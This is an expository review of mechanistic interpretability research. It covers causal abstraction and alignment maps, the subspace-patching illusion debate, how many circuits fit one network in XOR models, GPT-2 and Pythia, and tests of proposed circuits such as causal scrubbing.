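Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with unlimited freedom the evidence is worth nothing. Their theorem has five premises:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, which is true of text.
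- No two inputs produce the same hidden state in any layer. They prove that this is almost certain for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it. This can fail in theory but seems to hold for language models.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
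- The network solves the task.

If all five hold, then any algorithm for the same task is a causal abstraction of the network under some alignment map. (The theorem covers interventions that use values taken from real inputs, as DAS does.)

Roughly, the argument is that a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable in the algorithm and give it its own coordinates, because a hidden state contains everything about the input (the second premise). Copying those coordinates from a source usually creates a combination that no real input produces. The map can send that combination to any unused hidden state, and by the third premise, one of those states gives the output specified by the algorithm. The fifth premise covers the case where source and base are the same input. The hidden state then doesn't change, so the network must already give the correct output.

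The three-number example shows what the second premise contributes. The hidden layer $(a, b+c)$ is the same for the inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), although $S$ is 1 for the former and 0 for the latter, so no map can recover $S$. Now add a third activation, $h_3 = b$, that nothing reads. The network still outputs $h_1 + h_2$, but an alignment map can use the new coordinates

$$(h_1 + h_3,\quad h_2 - h_3,\quad h_3) = (a+b,\ c,\ b).$$

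For the base and source above, these are (3, 3, 2) and (9, 7, 5). Copying the first coordinate gives (9, 3, 2), which translates back to the activations (7, 5, 2) and an output of 12. This matches the algorithm's output, as it does for every pair, so the IIA is 100%. The network adds $b$ to $c$ and never uses $a + b$, yet it passes as an implementation of the algorithm that computes $a + b$ first.

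Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find such maps in practice. They first trained a three-layer network to almost perfect accuracy on hierarchical equality, the task of deciding whether "$x_1$ equals $x_2$" and "$x_3$ equals $x_4$" have the same truth value. They then compared three kinds of map: one that leaves the neurons as they are, a linear one, and a non-linear one built from an invertible neural network. With linear maps, the IIA for an algorithm that computes both equalities fell sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer stores the two results separately there. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the network stores the variables. Even in a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%.

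They also tested the indirect-object task on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task. However, a non-linear map reached 100% IIA on the randomly initialised model at every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every training step.

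These random models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and they can easily be detected by running them without an intervention. The alignment map has no effect on such a run, and the random model gets the answer wrong while the algorithm gets it right. The alignment map must therefore be supplying computation that the model can't do. This check is useless for a trained model that solves the task, because every correct algorithm then gives the same answers as the model on ordinary runs.

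The experiments don't quite show that every algorithm fits in practice. A third algorithm for hierarchical equality, which stores $x_1$ in its internal variable, stayed at an IIA of around 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the non-linear map still being too small.

### Limiting the maps

Allowing only simple maps may solve only part of the problem. The theorem does not apply to linear maps, and in the 410-million-parameter model the linear IIA rose during training along with the model's accuracy. No rotation reproduces the result in the three-number example, because a patch in rotated coordinates has to write along the same directions it reads, whereas the misleading map reads $h_1 + h_3$ and writes only to $h_1$. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify their intuition that the linear results are more trustworthy. The linear IIA was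 also sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so linear maps may learn part of the task too.

Another reply is to require that an alignment work on new inputs. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, and its proof relies on complete knowledge of the network's hidden states, which Sutter and colleagues compare to extreme overfitting. When they trained on one set of names and tested on another, the IIA on the indirect-object task was low, which is good evidence that the non-linear map had memorised facts about particular names. But the same maps generalised to unseen sentences with familiar names, so a result on held-out data means little unless researchers report how the test inputs differ from the training inputs.

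A limit on the maps would be less arbitrary if it followed from a theory of how networks encode information. The linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts in linear subspaces, would justify linear maps, but the evidence for it is mixed. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that small recurrent networks have clearly non-linear representations, but that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. Since most searches use linear maps, the lack of known examples is weak evidence that there are none. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) offers a theory of why concepts come to behave like directions, but reports that real networks seldom reach the ideal that the theory's simplest version predicts. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.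 Researchers with reason to expect linear encoding can restrict the map, and others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers faced the same trade-off in earlier work on probes, which are classifiers that read concepts from activations, and never resolved it.

### The subspace-patching illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that even rotations, the strictest maps in common use for DAS, can mislead, through the same effect as in the earlier example of singular and plural subjects. Its smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$, with hidden layer $(x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$. The first activation doesn't affect the output, the second is dormant, and only the third carries the signal.

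Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5. Copying $h_3$ from the source gives the hidden state (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as expected. Patching along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead gives (3, 2, 1) and the same output, 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so the output alone doesn't distinguish the two patches.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, where the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. They used DAS to find one direction for this position signal in the residual stream after layer 8 and another inside that layer's MLP block, a component that Wang and colleagues had not found to matter. They then removed the part of each direction that does not affect later computation. This part is easy to define in the MLP block, because a matrix reduces 3,072 activations to 768 and so discards at least three-quarters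 of the dimensions. For the residual stream, they removed the part that does not affect the three name movers' queries. The table gives the fall in the logit difference, where 0% means no change and more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The last column shows how often the model's prediction switched to the wrong name.

| What was patched | Fall in logit difference | Predictions switched |
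|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual-stream direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when the ignored part is removed, but the MLP direction loses most of its effect. Patching the whole MLP block even makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Makelov and colleagues tested these directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so generalising to new inputs does not rule out the problem.

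They consider another explanation, that the MLP block contains two position signals that normally cancel and the patch changes only one of them. They think this is unlikely, mainly because they found an even stronger direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. If the effect appears without the learned weights, it is poor evidence of what the block has learned. They expect to find such directions in any MLP block that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

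Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Activations vary with the input in many directions, and there is no reason why a real representation should exclude those that later weights ignore. They argue that even the good direction in the copying network would fail the test. The part of $h_3$ that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect.

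However, this figure depends on leaving that vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length one, and after rescaling, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the problem worse, but that is incorrect for this example. They are still right to doubt the test. Even in this example, which was meant to explain the illusion, the misleading diagonal passes too because it has the same causally relevant part.

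Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They regard an interchange intervention accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything, since GPT-2 gets the task right more than 90% of the time. The logit difference can also change a lot when the model's prediction doesn't. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, but the prediction stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a signal, so three with this effect would together flip the answer. They also report the illusion for factual recall, where they found directions that make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each of these directions came from a single pair of facts, so DAS only had to learn to return the source's answer.

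The two sides agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got an IIA of 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP activations, and they too concluded that the MLP block carries hardly any position information. They disagree about what it would mean if a patch did reliably change behaviour through a normally inactive pathway. Makelov and colleagues would say that the experimenter had created a variable the network doesn't use, while Wu and colleagues would call it a discovery about the network's latent causal structure, since the network does respond that way. Makelov and colleagues have the better standard for a circuit hypothesis, because such a hypothesis concerns ordinary behaviour, even if their test for it is imperfect.

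*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure that involves no dormant direction. Suppose a model matches verbs to singular and plural subjects, and someone adds a neuron that records the subject's gender but that the rest of the model doesn't use. A linear map can combine this neuron and the direction that controls the verb into one coordinate. Copying that coordinate from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" then changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose the verb by gender. The model regularly uses the direction that changes the output, but that direction represents number, not gender. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in real models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

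An ordinary run would reveal the problem in the gender example, because the model still writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". The same kind of problem is harder to detect in the three-number network, because both algorithms always give the same sum. Detecting it requires looking more closely at what the patch reads and writes.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If many algorithms can plausibly describe one network, it may be easier to determine whether two networks work in the same way. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* makes this comparison without deciding which algorithm is correct. It counts two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, and estimates equivalence with a score called congruity.

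The procedure starts with a circuit for each network and makes variants of the network by altering components outside the circuit. These variants should still run the same algorithm. It then measures how well a linear transformation can turn the activations of one variant into those of another. In each trial, it asks whether two variants of network 1 are at least as close to each other as one of them is to a variant of network 2, and then asks the same with the networks' roles reversed. If both networks run the same algorithm, each answer should be yes about half the time, which makes one yes per trial on average. If the algorithms differ, both answers should be yes. With $s$ yeses in $n$ trials, the score is

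$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|,$$

which is close to 1 for equivalent networks and close to 0 for different ones.

The method worked well in a test where the right answer was known. The test used transformers built by hand to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They ran six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 variants of each. Pairs of networks running the same algorithm scored high. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

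On the indirect-object task, the average score was 0.73 within one model family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between the two families, GPT-2 and Pythia. This matches earlier reports that the two families use different circuits. If the result holds up, researchers could study Pythia 160M and apply what they learn to Pythia 2.8B. However, the variants depend on those same published circuits. If a circuit leaves out a pathway that matters, altering the "unimportant" components may change the algorithm, so any ambiguity in the choice of circuit also affects the method. The method also compares activations through linear transformations, which brings back the assumption of linear encoding.

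A high score can connect an unfamiliar process to a better understood one, though it doesn't identify the algorithm they share. The last experiment compared how GPT-2 predicts ordinary text with how it names parts of speech. The score was 0.48 over all tokens and clearly higher for full stops, question marks and closing brackets, which depend mostly on grammar. For articles and prepositions, it was no higher than average.

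## How many circuits fit the same network

The most direct way to find out whether a circuit is unique is to test every possible one. This is feasible only in tiny networks, because each extra connection can be kept or dropped, which doubles the number of subgraphs. Méloux and colleagues did it for a network that computes XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. The network has 18 connections, so it has at most $2^{18}$, or 262,144, subgraphs.

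### Every circuit in an XOR network

Méloux and colleagues ran each candidate circuit on its own, with every other neuron and connection removed. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on all the test inputs, which they called perfect. They then tried to read the neurons in each perfect circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

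They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that behave like each algorithm's intermediate variables. They required a perfect score on interchange interventions and found 159 distinct matches, including some for each algorithm.

These totals overstate how many rival explanations there are. For another XOR network of the same size, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings of one circuit, which use only six different sets of thresholds. Readings with the same thresholds agree on the value of every neuron for every real input, and differ only over combinations of neuron values that never occur. In some of them, for example, one neuron computes NAND of the inputs (1 unless both are 1) and another computes NOR (1 only if both are 0). NOR can't be 1 while NAND is 0, so a later neuron that takes in both could be an OR gate or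 a copy of the NAND neuron, and its output would be the same for every real input. Forcing the two neurons into the missing combination would show which reading is right.

Of 56 formulas for XOR tested on that second network, four matched it perfectly. All four check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combine the two answers. They differ only in where they put a negation or in whether they repeat a step. Apart from such trivial rewriting, the network's algorithm is therefore close to unique among the formulas tested. However, it can be located in more than one place, because either of two neurons in the first hidden layer can stand for "at least one input is 1".

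### Treating excluded parts as absent

The count of 85 also depends on removing everything outside the circuit, the same test on which three circuits tied in the OR model. This test shows that a circuit is sufficient on its own, but not whether the excluded neurons affect the output when the whole network is running. The count treats two circuits as distinct whether they differ by one dispensable connection or take entirely different routes through the network.

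Removal can lower the count as well as raise it. If an excluded neuron normally supplies a constant value that later neurons depend on, removing it breaks a circuit that would have passed if the experimenter had held the neuron at its average. A different treatment of the excluded parts would therefore change the count, and could increase it.

The 159 algorithm matches don't depend on this choice, because interchange interventions leave the whole network running. Deleting the excluded parts is therefore not the only cause of non-uniqueness in these networks. The tied sets of edges in *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* support this conclusion, since that test also swapped activations in an intact network.

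### What makes the number grow or shrink

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on networks with hidden layers of two to five neurons. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of algorithm matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. The medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation.

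The circuit figures are lower bounds, because Méloux and colleagues tested only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network. But wider networks also have far more candidate circuits. A network with hidden layers of two neurons has $2^{10}$ possible sets of connections, and one with hidden layers of five has $2^{40}$, about a billion times as many. So a larger count in a wider network doesn't mean that a randomly chosen circuit is more likely to pass.

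By contrast, when Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the average number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then stopped changing significantly. They had expected the fall because a network with several tasks has less spare capacity for each.

Training data also affected the counts. Networks trained on noisy inputs had 28.6 perfect circuits on average, compared with 52.3 without noise, but each circuit had about seven times as many readings. Uneven training data, with some inputs much more common than others, led to more circuits. Training to a lower error made little difference. Even some untrained networks that happened to compute a gate had several explanations, so the ambiguity can arise without training.

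*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a 2026 workshop paper on similar small networks, reports the same finding about width and also finds that task complexity strongly predicts how many circuits fit. On simpler tasks, the networks ended up with one causal pathway but more redundant circuits. If so, many circuits can coexist with a single causal pathway from input to output. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly related to uniqueness, so training for sparsity may not do much to make circuits identifiable.

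To test a more realistic task, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last layers, which take in three numbers and have two hidden layers of three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduce the network's output. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 as well. The ambiguity therefore also occurs in a larger network trained on real data. But the part they searched is tiny, and they made its layers narrow so that they could search it.

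### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

A language model has too many possible circuits to enumerate. GPT-2 small has roughly 32,500 edges when the nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks and each head's queries, keys and values are counted separately. Researchers instead run a search many times and compare the circuits it returns. If the circuits differ, they may be rival explanations of how the model works, or different subsets of one mechanism whose parts can substitute for each other.

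In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that no single circuit should be called the mechanism. Their program learns which edges of GPT-2 to keep and sets the signal along all the others to zero. After finding one circuit, it searches again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. On the indirect-object task, this produced two circuits that both scored the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. One had 1,158 edges and the other 1,289. They shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of those that appear in either circuit. On eight other benchmarks, the overlap between two accurate circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11%.

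Chen and colleagues describe these overlaps as close to chance. For the indirect-object task, the two circuits share 96 edges, about twice the roughly 46 that two random sets of edges of the same sizes would share. That is still a very small overlap for two circuits that perform the same task.

They then ran the search 20 times. Without the penalty, the average circuit had 987 edges, but only 20 edges appeared in all 20 circuits. With the penalty, only 11 did. This is a strict measure of agreement, because an edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each circuit has only a 12% chance of appearing in all 20. But 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges, so the search does consistently find a small set of the same edges.

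A circuit with only that core's 11 edges was over 90% accurate, and one with just three of them was 86.7% accurate. The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and then to the logits.

This chain may solve the task differently from the full model. It ends at a negative name mover from Wang and colleagues' circuit, a head that normally attends to the right name and lowers its logit. In the three-edge circuit, the head's query and key inputs are zero, so it spreads its attention evenly. It then takes in the repeated name twice and the other name once, and should lower the repeated name's logit more. If this explanation is correct, the circuit reaches the right answer by a shortcut, favoring the name that appears less often.

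Chen and colleagues also asked whether the task can be done without these edges. Removing all three from the circuits they had already found lowered the average accuracy to 52.3%, about the same as guessing. When they forbade the edges from the start, the search found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. They did find accurate circuits without the edges after splitting the sentences by which name comes first. They conclude that the core looks indispensable only when one treats the task as a whole. But within each half, the right answer is always in the same place, so these circuits may be solving an easier task. For example, a circuit could copy the first name every time and never detect which name is repeated.

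In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Testing the edges one at a time would therefore not reveal their combined effect. The result is odd for a chain, since removing one edge should break it as thoroughly as removing two. Removing two may affect other routes that pass through the same components.

A more general reason to expect many circuits is that additive contributions can reach a yes-or-no threshold in many combinations. Suppose 20 edges each add 1 to the margin between the right name and the wrong one, and a circuit needs a margin of 6. Any six edges then form a circuit that would fail if one were removed. There are 38,760 such circuits, including sets of three that share no edges. Chen and colleagues prove a version of this for networks that are approximately linear near the inputs in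 question. The proof doesn't require backup components, and none of the 20 edges in the example has to duplicate another's computation.

Chen and colleagues' two circuits show that GPT-2 contains different sets of edges that can each do the task alone. Their experiments don't establish their further claim that the circuits are all active when the model runs normally. Setting everything outside a circuit to zero changes the inputs to the remaining components, so each circuit may run on activations that the intact model never produces.

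### Different edges, same copying mechanism

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It tests five Pythia models on a copying task in which the words' meanings don't matter. The model is given five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, and should continue with the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were, drawing them from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four.

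The program ACDC extracted circuits for each band and model. It works through the computation graph and removes any edge it can patch without much effect on the output. The patched values come from an altered input in which random words replace the repeated ones. Three runs for each of five conditions in five models gave 75 circuits.

Two circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and circuits for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model. A researcher who compared only the graphs could easily conclude that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

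To test this, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions and added the edges unique to one condition. If those unique edges were specialised for rare words, for example, they should help with rare words much more than with common ones.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Circuit accuracy kept by edges common to all conditions | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
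|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 71% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 67% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 53% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 45% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 14% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The gains were almost the same on every band, so the effect of the unique edges isn't specific to the words that led ACDC to select them. The edges do something useful, because adding the same number of random edges gained only one to three points. But they were unstable, and only about 1% of them appeared in all three runs for their band.

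The unique edges were replaceable. In every model above 70M parameters, a circuit made of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common edges and the full circuit. The heads in the common part also fit the standard account of copying. They include a high proportion of the previous token heads and, in the 1.4B model, all 25 heads that show the attention pattern of an induction head. The unique edges more often involve heads that attend mainly to the start of the text or spread their attention widely.

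This is good evidence for one mechanism at the level of heads and their roles, but the evidence about edges is less clear. In the 1.4B model, the edges common to all conditions keep only 14% of the circuit's accuracy, so the shared mechanism can't consist of those edges alone. It seems to need additional edges, which ACDC can select in several ways.

Two other results qualify the claim that the circuits are interchangeable. In the 1.4B model, circuits for rare words were 92.1% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rare ones. The paper attributes this to the rare-word circuits being larger. In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, the asymmetry was mostly reversed. Circuits with similar average accuracy can also behave somewhat differently, since pairs of circuits in the larger models agreed on which examples they got right only 78% to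 93% of the time.

The researchers also copied the residual stream at the final position from a run with a word from one band into a run with a word from another. In models above 70M parameters, the output followed the copied activations at least 94% of the time. This suggests that rare and common words lead to compatible representations by that point. It doesn't show that the same edges produced them, because the swap replaces the whole stream regardless of which components wrote to it.

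Many studies score a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of its components, even edges that the search rejected, which would have hidden the disagreement about edges. In the 1.4B model, scoring the common edges this way raised their accuracy by 85 percentage points. Wang and colleagues also kept or ablated whole heads, so the 87% score of their indirect-object circuit is evidence about its heads but not about the edges between them.

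### Groups of neurons that produce the same change

Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions like the one about *The Lion King*. For each model, he kept the 10 or 11 it answered correctly with a clear margin. He then selected 12 neurons for each question, few enough to test all 4,096 subsets, and patched each subset with activations from a run on only the first step.

Patching all 12 neurons made the model prefer the wrong answer in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B, while patching 12 random neurons never did. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, and in most cases four or fewer.

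Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma, counting only questions where the full group worked. The Qwen questions also had the largest margins to overcome, so the difference may reflect the models' confidence more than how their neurons are organised. Even when many subsets worked, they sometimes overlapped. In Qwen's *Lion King* question, the four subsets Yavuz checked by generating text all contained the same two neurons.

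Each group's effects carried over to other phrasings of its question but were much weaker on different questions. In Qwen, for example, patching a group reduced the margin by a median of 152% on its own question and 18% on others. But patching in activations from an unrelated question also reduced the margin by 85% or more in all three models, so much of the effect comes from disturbing the right answer rather than inserting the wrong one.

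These results fit the additive account better than the idea of two competing algorithms. But the experiment only shows which neurons can change the answer when patched, and the model may not use the same neurons to produce the right answer. It also provides no evidence about neurons outside the 12. Yavuz chose each group mostly for the effects of its individual neurons, so he may have missed neurons that matter only in combination.

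### Agreement that is not specific to the task

Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that finding the same circuit for a task every time is not enough reassurance. They extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects and science questions, in five models with two to four billion parameters. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and once with individual MLP neurons, each time keeping the 10% of nodes with the highest estimated effect. Their main method was EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each node instead of patching them one by one.

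They counted a node as part of the task's circuit if it appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples. Across models and tasks, these nodes made up a median of 88.6% of a single example's circuit when the nodes were heads and MLP blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons.

The stable circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks' circuits did on average. For circuits of neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks. Of these, 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which mostly attended to a marker at the start of the text. A search that consistently returns components like these may be finding parts of the model that every task needs.

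Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani repeated the search with relevance patching, which, like EAP-IG, estimates effects without patching each node, but uses a different rule for passing credit back through the network. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

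The variation among circuits of neurons is not clear evidence of rival explanations, because examples of the same task differ in content. A model may well use different neurons to add 12 and 30 than to add 47 and 8. Li and Subramani didn't test whether the neurons selected for one example could replace those selected for another. In a preliminary test on Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features gave results much like those for neurons, so switching to learned features doesn't obviously give circuits that are both stable and specific.

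### Rival explanations or interchangeable parts

Chen and colleagues disagree with *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, although Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. The disagreement comes partly from how each search treats the edges it leaves out. Chen and colleagues set them to zero, and so look for circuits that can work alone. In the Pythia experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the excluded edges carry activations from an altered sentence, which still supply information about position and ordinary text. When the researchers used zeros instead, the accuracy of the circuits they tested fell to near chance in models with 410 million parameters or more.

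The Pythia test is more relevant to claims about how a model ordinarily does a task, because it runs the components in conditions closer to normal. Circuits that work alone can rely on shortcuts that appear only when the rest of the network is disabled, as the three-edge circuit may do. Chen and colleagues' circuits still show that working in isolation, which their field often treats as a mark of a good circuit, is far too weak a criterion to single one out.

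How much the circuits differ also depends on what they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran another search method, Edge Pruning, with two different goals. When a circuit only had to favour the right answer, the lowest overlap between two indirect-object circuits was 6.4%. When it had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. The stricter goal therefore ruled out some of the alternatives, though 34% is still far from a unique graph. It may have done so partly by requiring edges unrelated to the task, since predicting the whole distribution involves more than choosing between two names.

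The case for a single mechanism needs evidence that the tests could detect two mechanisms if there were two, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides some. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations had already confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the circuit tests detected the difference. This makes it less likely that the tests missed a large difference between rare and common words. They could still miss differences between features inside a head, or in what the same edge does at different token positions.

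Other evidence suggests that some circuits are real rivals. *Explanation Multiplicity* reports competing circuits that can't replace each other. In the XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for two algorithms that have different intermediate steps, not just different connections between the same steps. Neither finding transfers directly to copying in Pythia, where the main heads keep the same roles across circuits. It is reasonable to think that each reading is right in some cases, and that comparing graphs alone can't show which one applies.

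A circuit diagram can be wrong even where the parts are interchangeable. If either of two edges is enough to produce the behaviour, a diagram that includes only one has the same error as the circuit {A} in the OR model. It correctly shows a route that works but implies that blocking this route would stop the behaviour.

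## Tests of a single proposed circuit

Most published tests examine a single circuit because researchers usually propose only one. Failing a test can refute that circuit, but passing favours it over other circuits only if they would have failed. The OR model is small enough to check whether they would. In that model, A and B both copy the input X, which is 1 with probability $p$, and the output Y is 1 when either copy is 1.

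### Causal scrubbing

An early general test came from an AI safety organisation in 2022, in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. It rests on the idea that a hypothesis about a network implies which activations one can swap between inputs without changing the behaviour. The test has four steps:

1. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a graph and states which part of the network each node stands for.
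2. For each test input, a program works backwards from the output. If the hypothesis says that a component matters, the program replaces its activation with the value from another input that gives the corresponding node the same value.
3. If the hypothesis says that a component doesn't matter, the program takes its activation from a random input.
4. The program measures the average loss (prediction error) of this "scrubbed" network and reports how much of the original performance remains. A score of 100% means that the average loss hasn't changed.

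A clear rise in the loss refutes the hypothesis, because some activation must have carried information that the hypothesis left out. Redwood Research used the test to refine an explanation of how a small language model continues repeated patterns and to study how another model classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced.

In the OR model, causal scrubbing refutes the circuit {A}. Because this circuit excludes B, causal scrubbing gives B its value from a random input X′, and the scrubbed network computes X OR X′. That is wrong when X is 0 and X′ is 1, which happens with probability $p(1-p)$, or 1/4 when $p = 1/2$. Circuit {B} fails in the same way, while {A, B} passes. All three circuits pass the plain faithfulness test, which sets excluded nodes to zero.

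However, {A, B} is not the only hypothesis that passes this test. Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that Y is A AND B, when it is actually A OR B. The program replaces A and B only with values from inputs that have the same X, so the two copies always agree, and AND gives the same answer as OR. The wrong gate therefore recovers 100% of the performance. A graph that puts the whole network in one node also recovers 100%, because it leaves the program nothing to swap. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues present the method as a test of what information each part of a model contains and how the model combines it, but the method can test how the model combines information only on the combinations that the swaps produce.

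Causal scrubbing can also pass a wrong hypothesis when errors cancel. Scheurer and colleagues (*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, 2023) tested it on artificial graphs whose true structure they knew. It identified correct hypotheses and could measure how wrong others were, but some wrong hypotheses recovered the full loss because scrubbing lowered the loss on some inputs and raised it on others. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.5 on half of its inputs and 1.5 on the rest, and scrubbing swaps the two. The average stays at 1, although the loss has changed on every input. Such cancellation is more likely when the model performs poorly to begin with, because there is more room for scrubbing to improve it by accident.

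The average unexplained effect, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use in path patching, avoids this problem by measuring the change on each input before averaging. The 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger and colleagues, describes causal scrubbing, path patching and circuit analysis in a common language, in which causal scrubbing is one choice of interventions among many.

### Equivalence, independence and minimality

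In 2024, Shi and colleagues turned three ideals for a circuit into statistical tests. The null hypothesis in each test is that the circuit meets the ideal, so a circuit passes unless the data provide strong evidence against that hypothesis.

The equivalence test asks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other. Let $\Delta$ be the circuit's score on an example minus the model's. The null hypothesis is

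$$H_0:\ \left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| < \epsilon.$$

Shi and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so the circuit should win on between 40% and 60% of examples.

The independence test removes the circuit and runs the rest of the network. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores, which is the null hypothesis. The test measures how strongly the two sets of scores depend on each other, then compares this with the dependence after shuffling the pairs.

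The minimality test checks a circuit for unnecessary edges. It removes one edge from the circuit and measures the average absolute change in the score. For comparison, it adds random paths, which are assumed to be useless, and measures the change from removing their edges. The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit's own edge changes the score more than removing at least 90% of the useless edges. A correction for the number of edges keeps a circuit with many edges from failing by chance.

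Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were already known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: compute a proportion | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a toy transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python docstrings, in a toy transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
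| Indirect objects, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are more informative than the passes because a small or noisy sample makes any null hypothesis harder to reject, which helps a circuit pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real failure.

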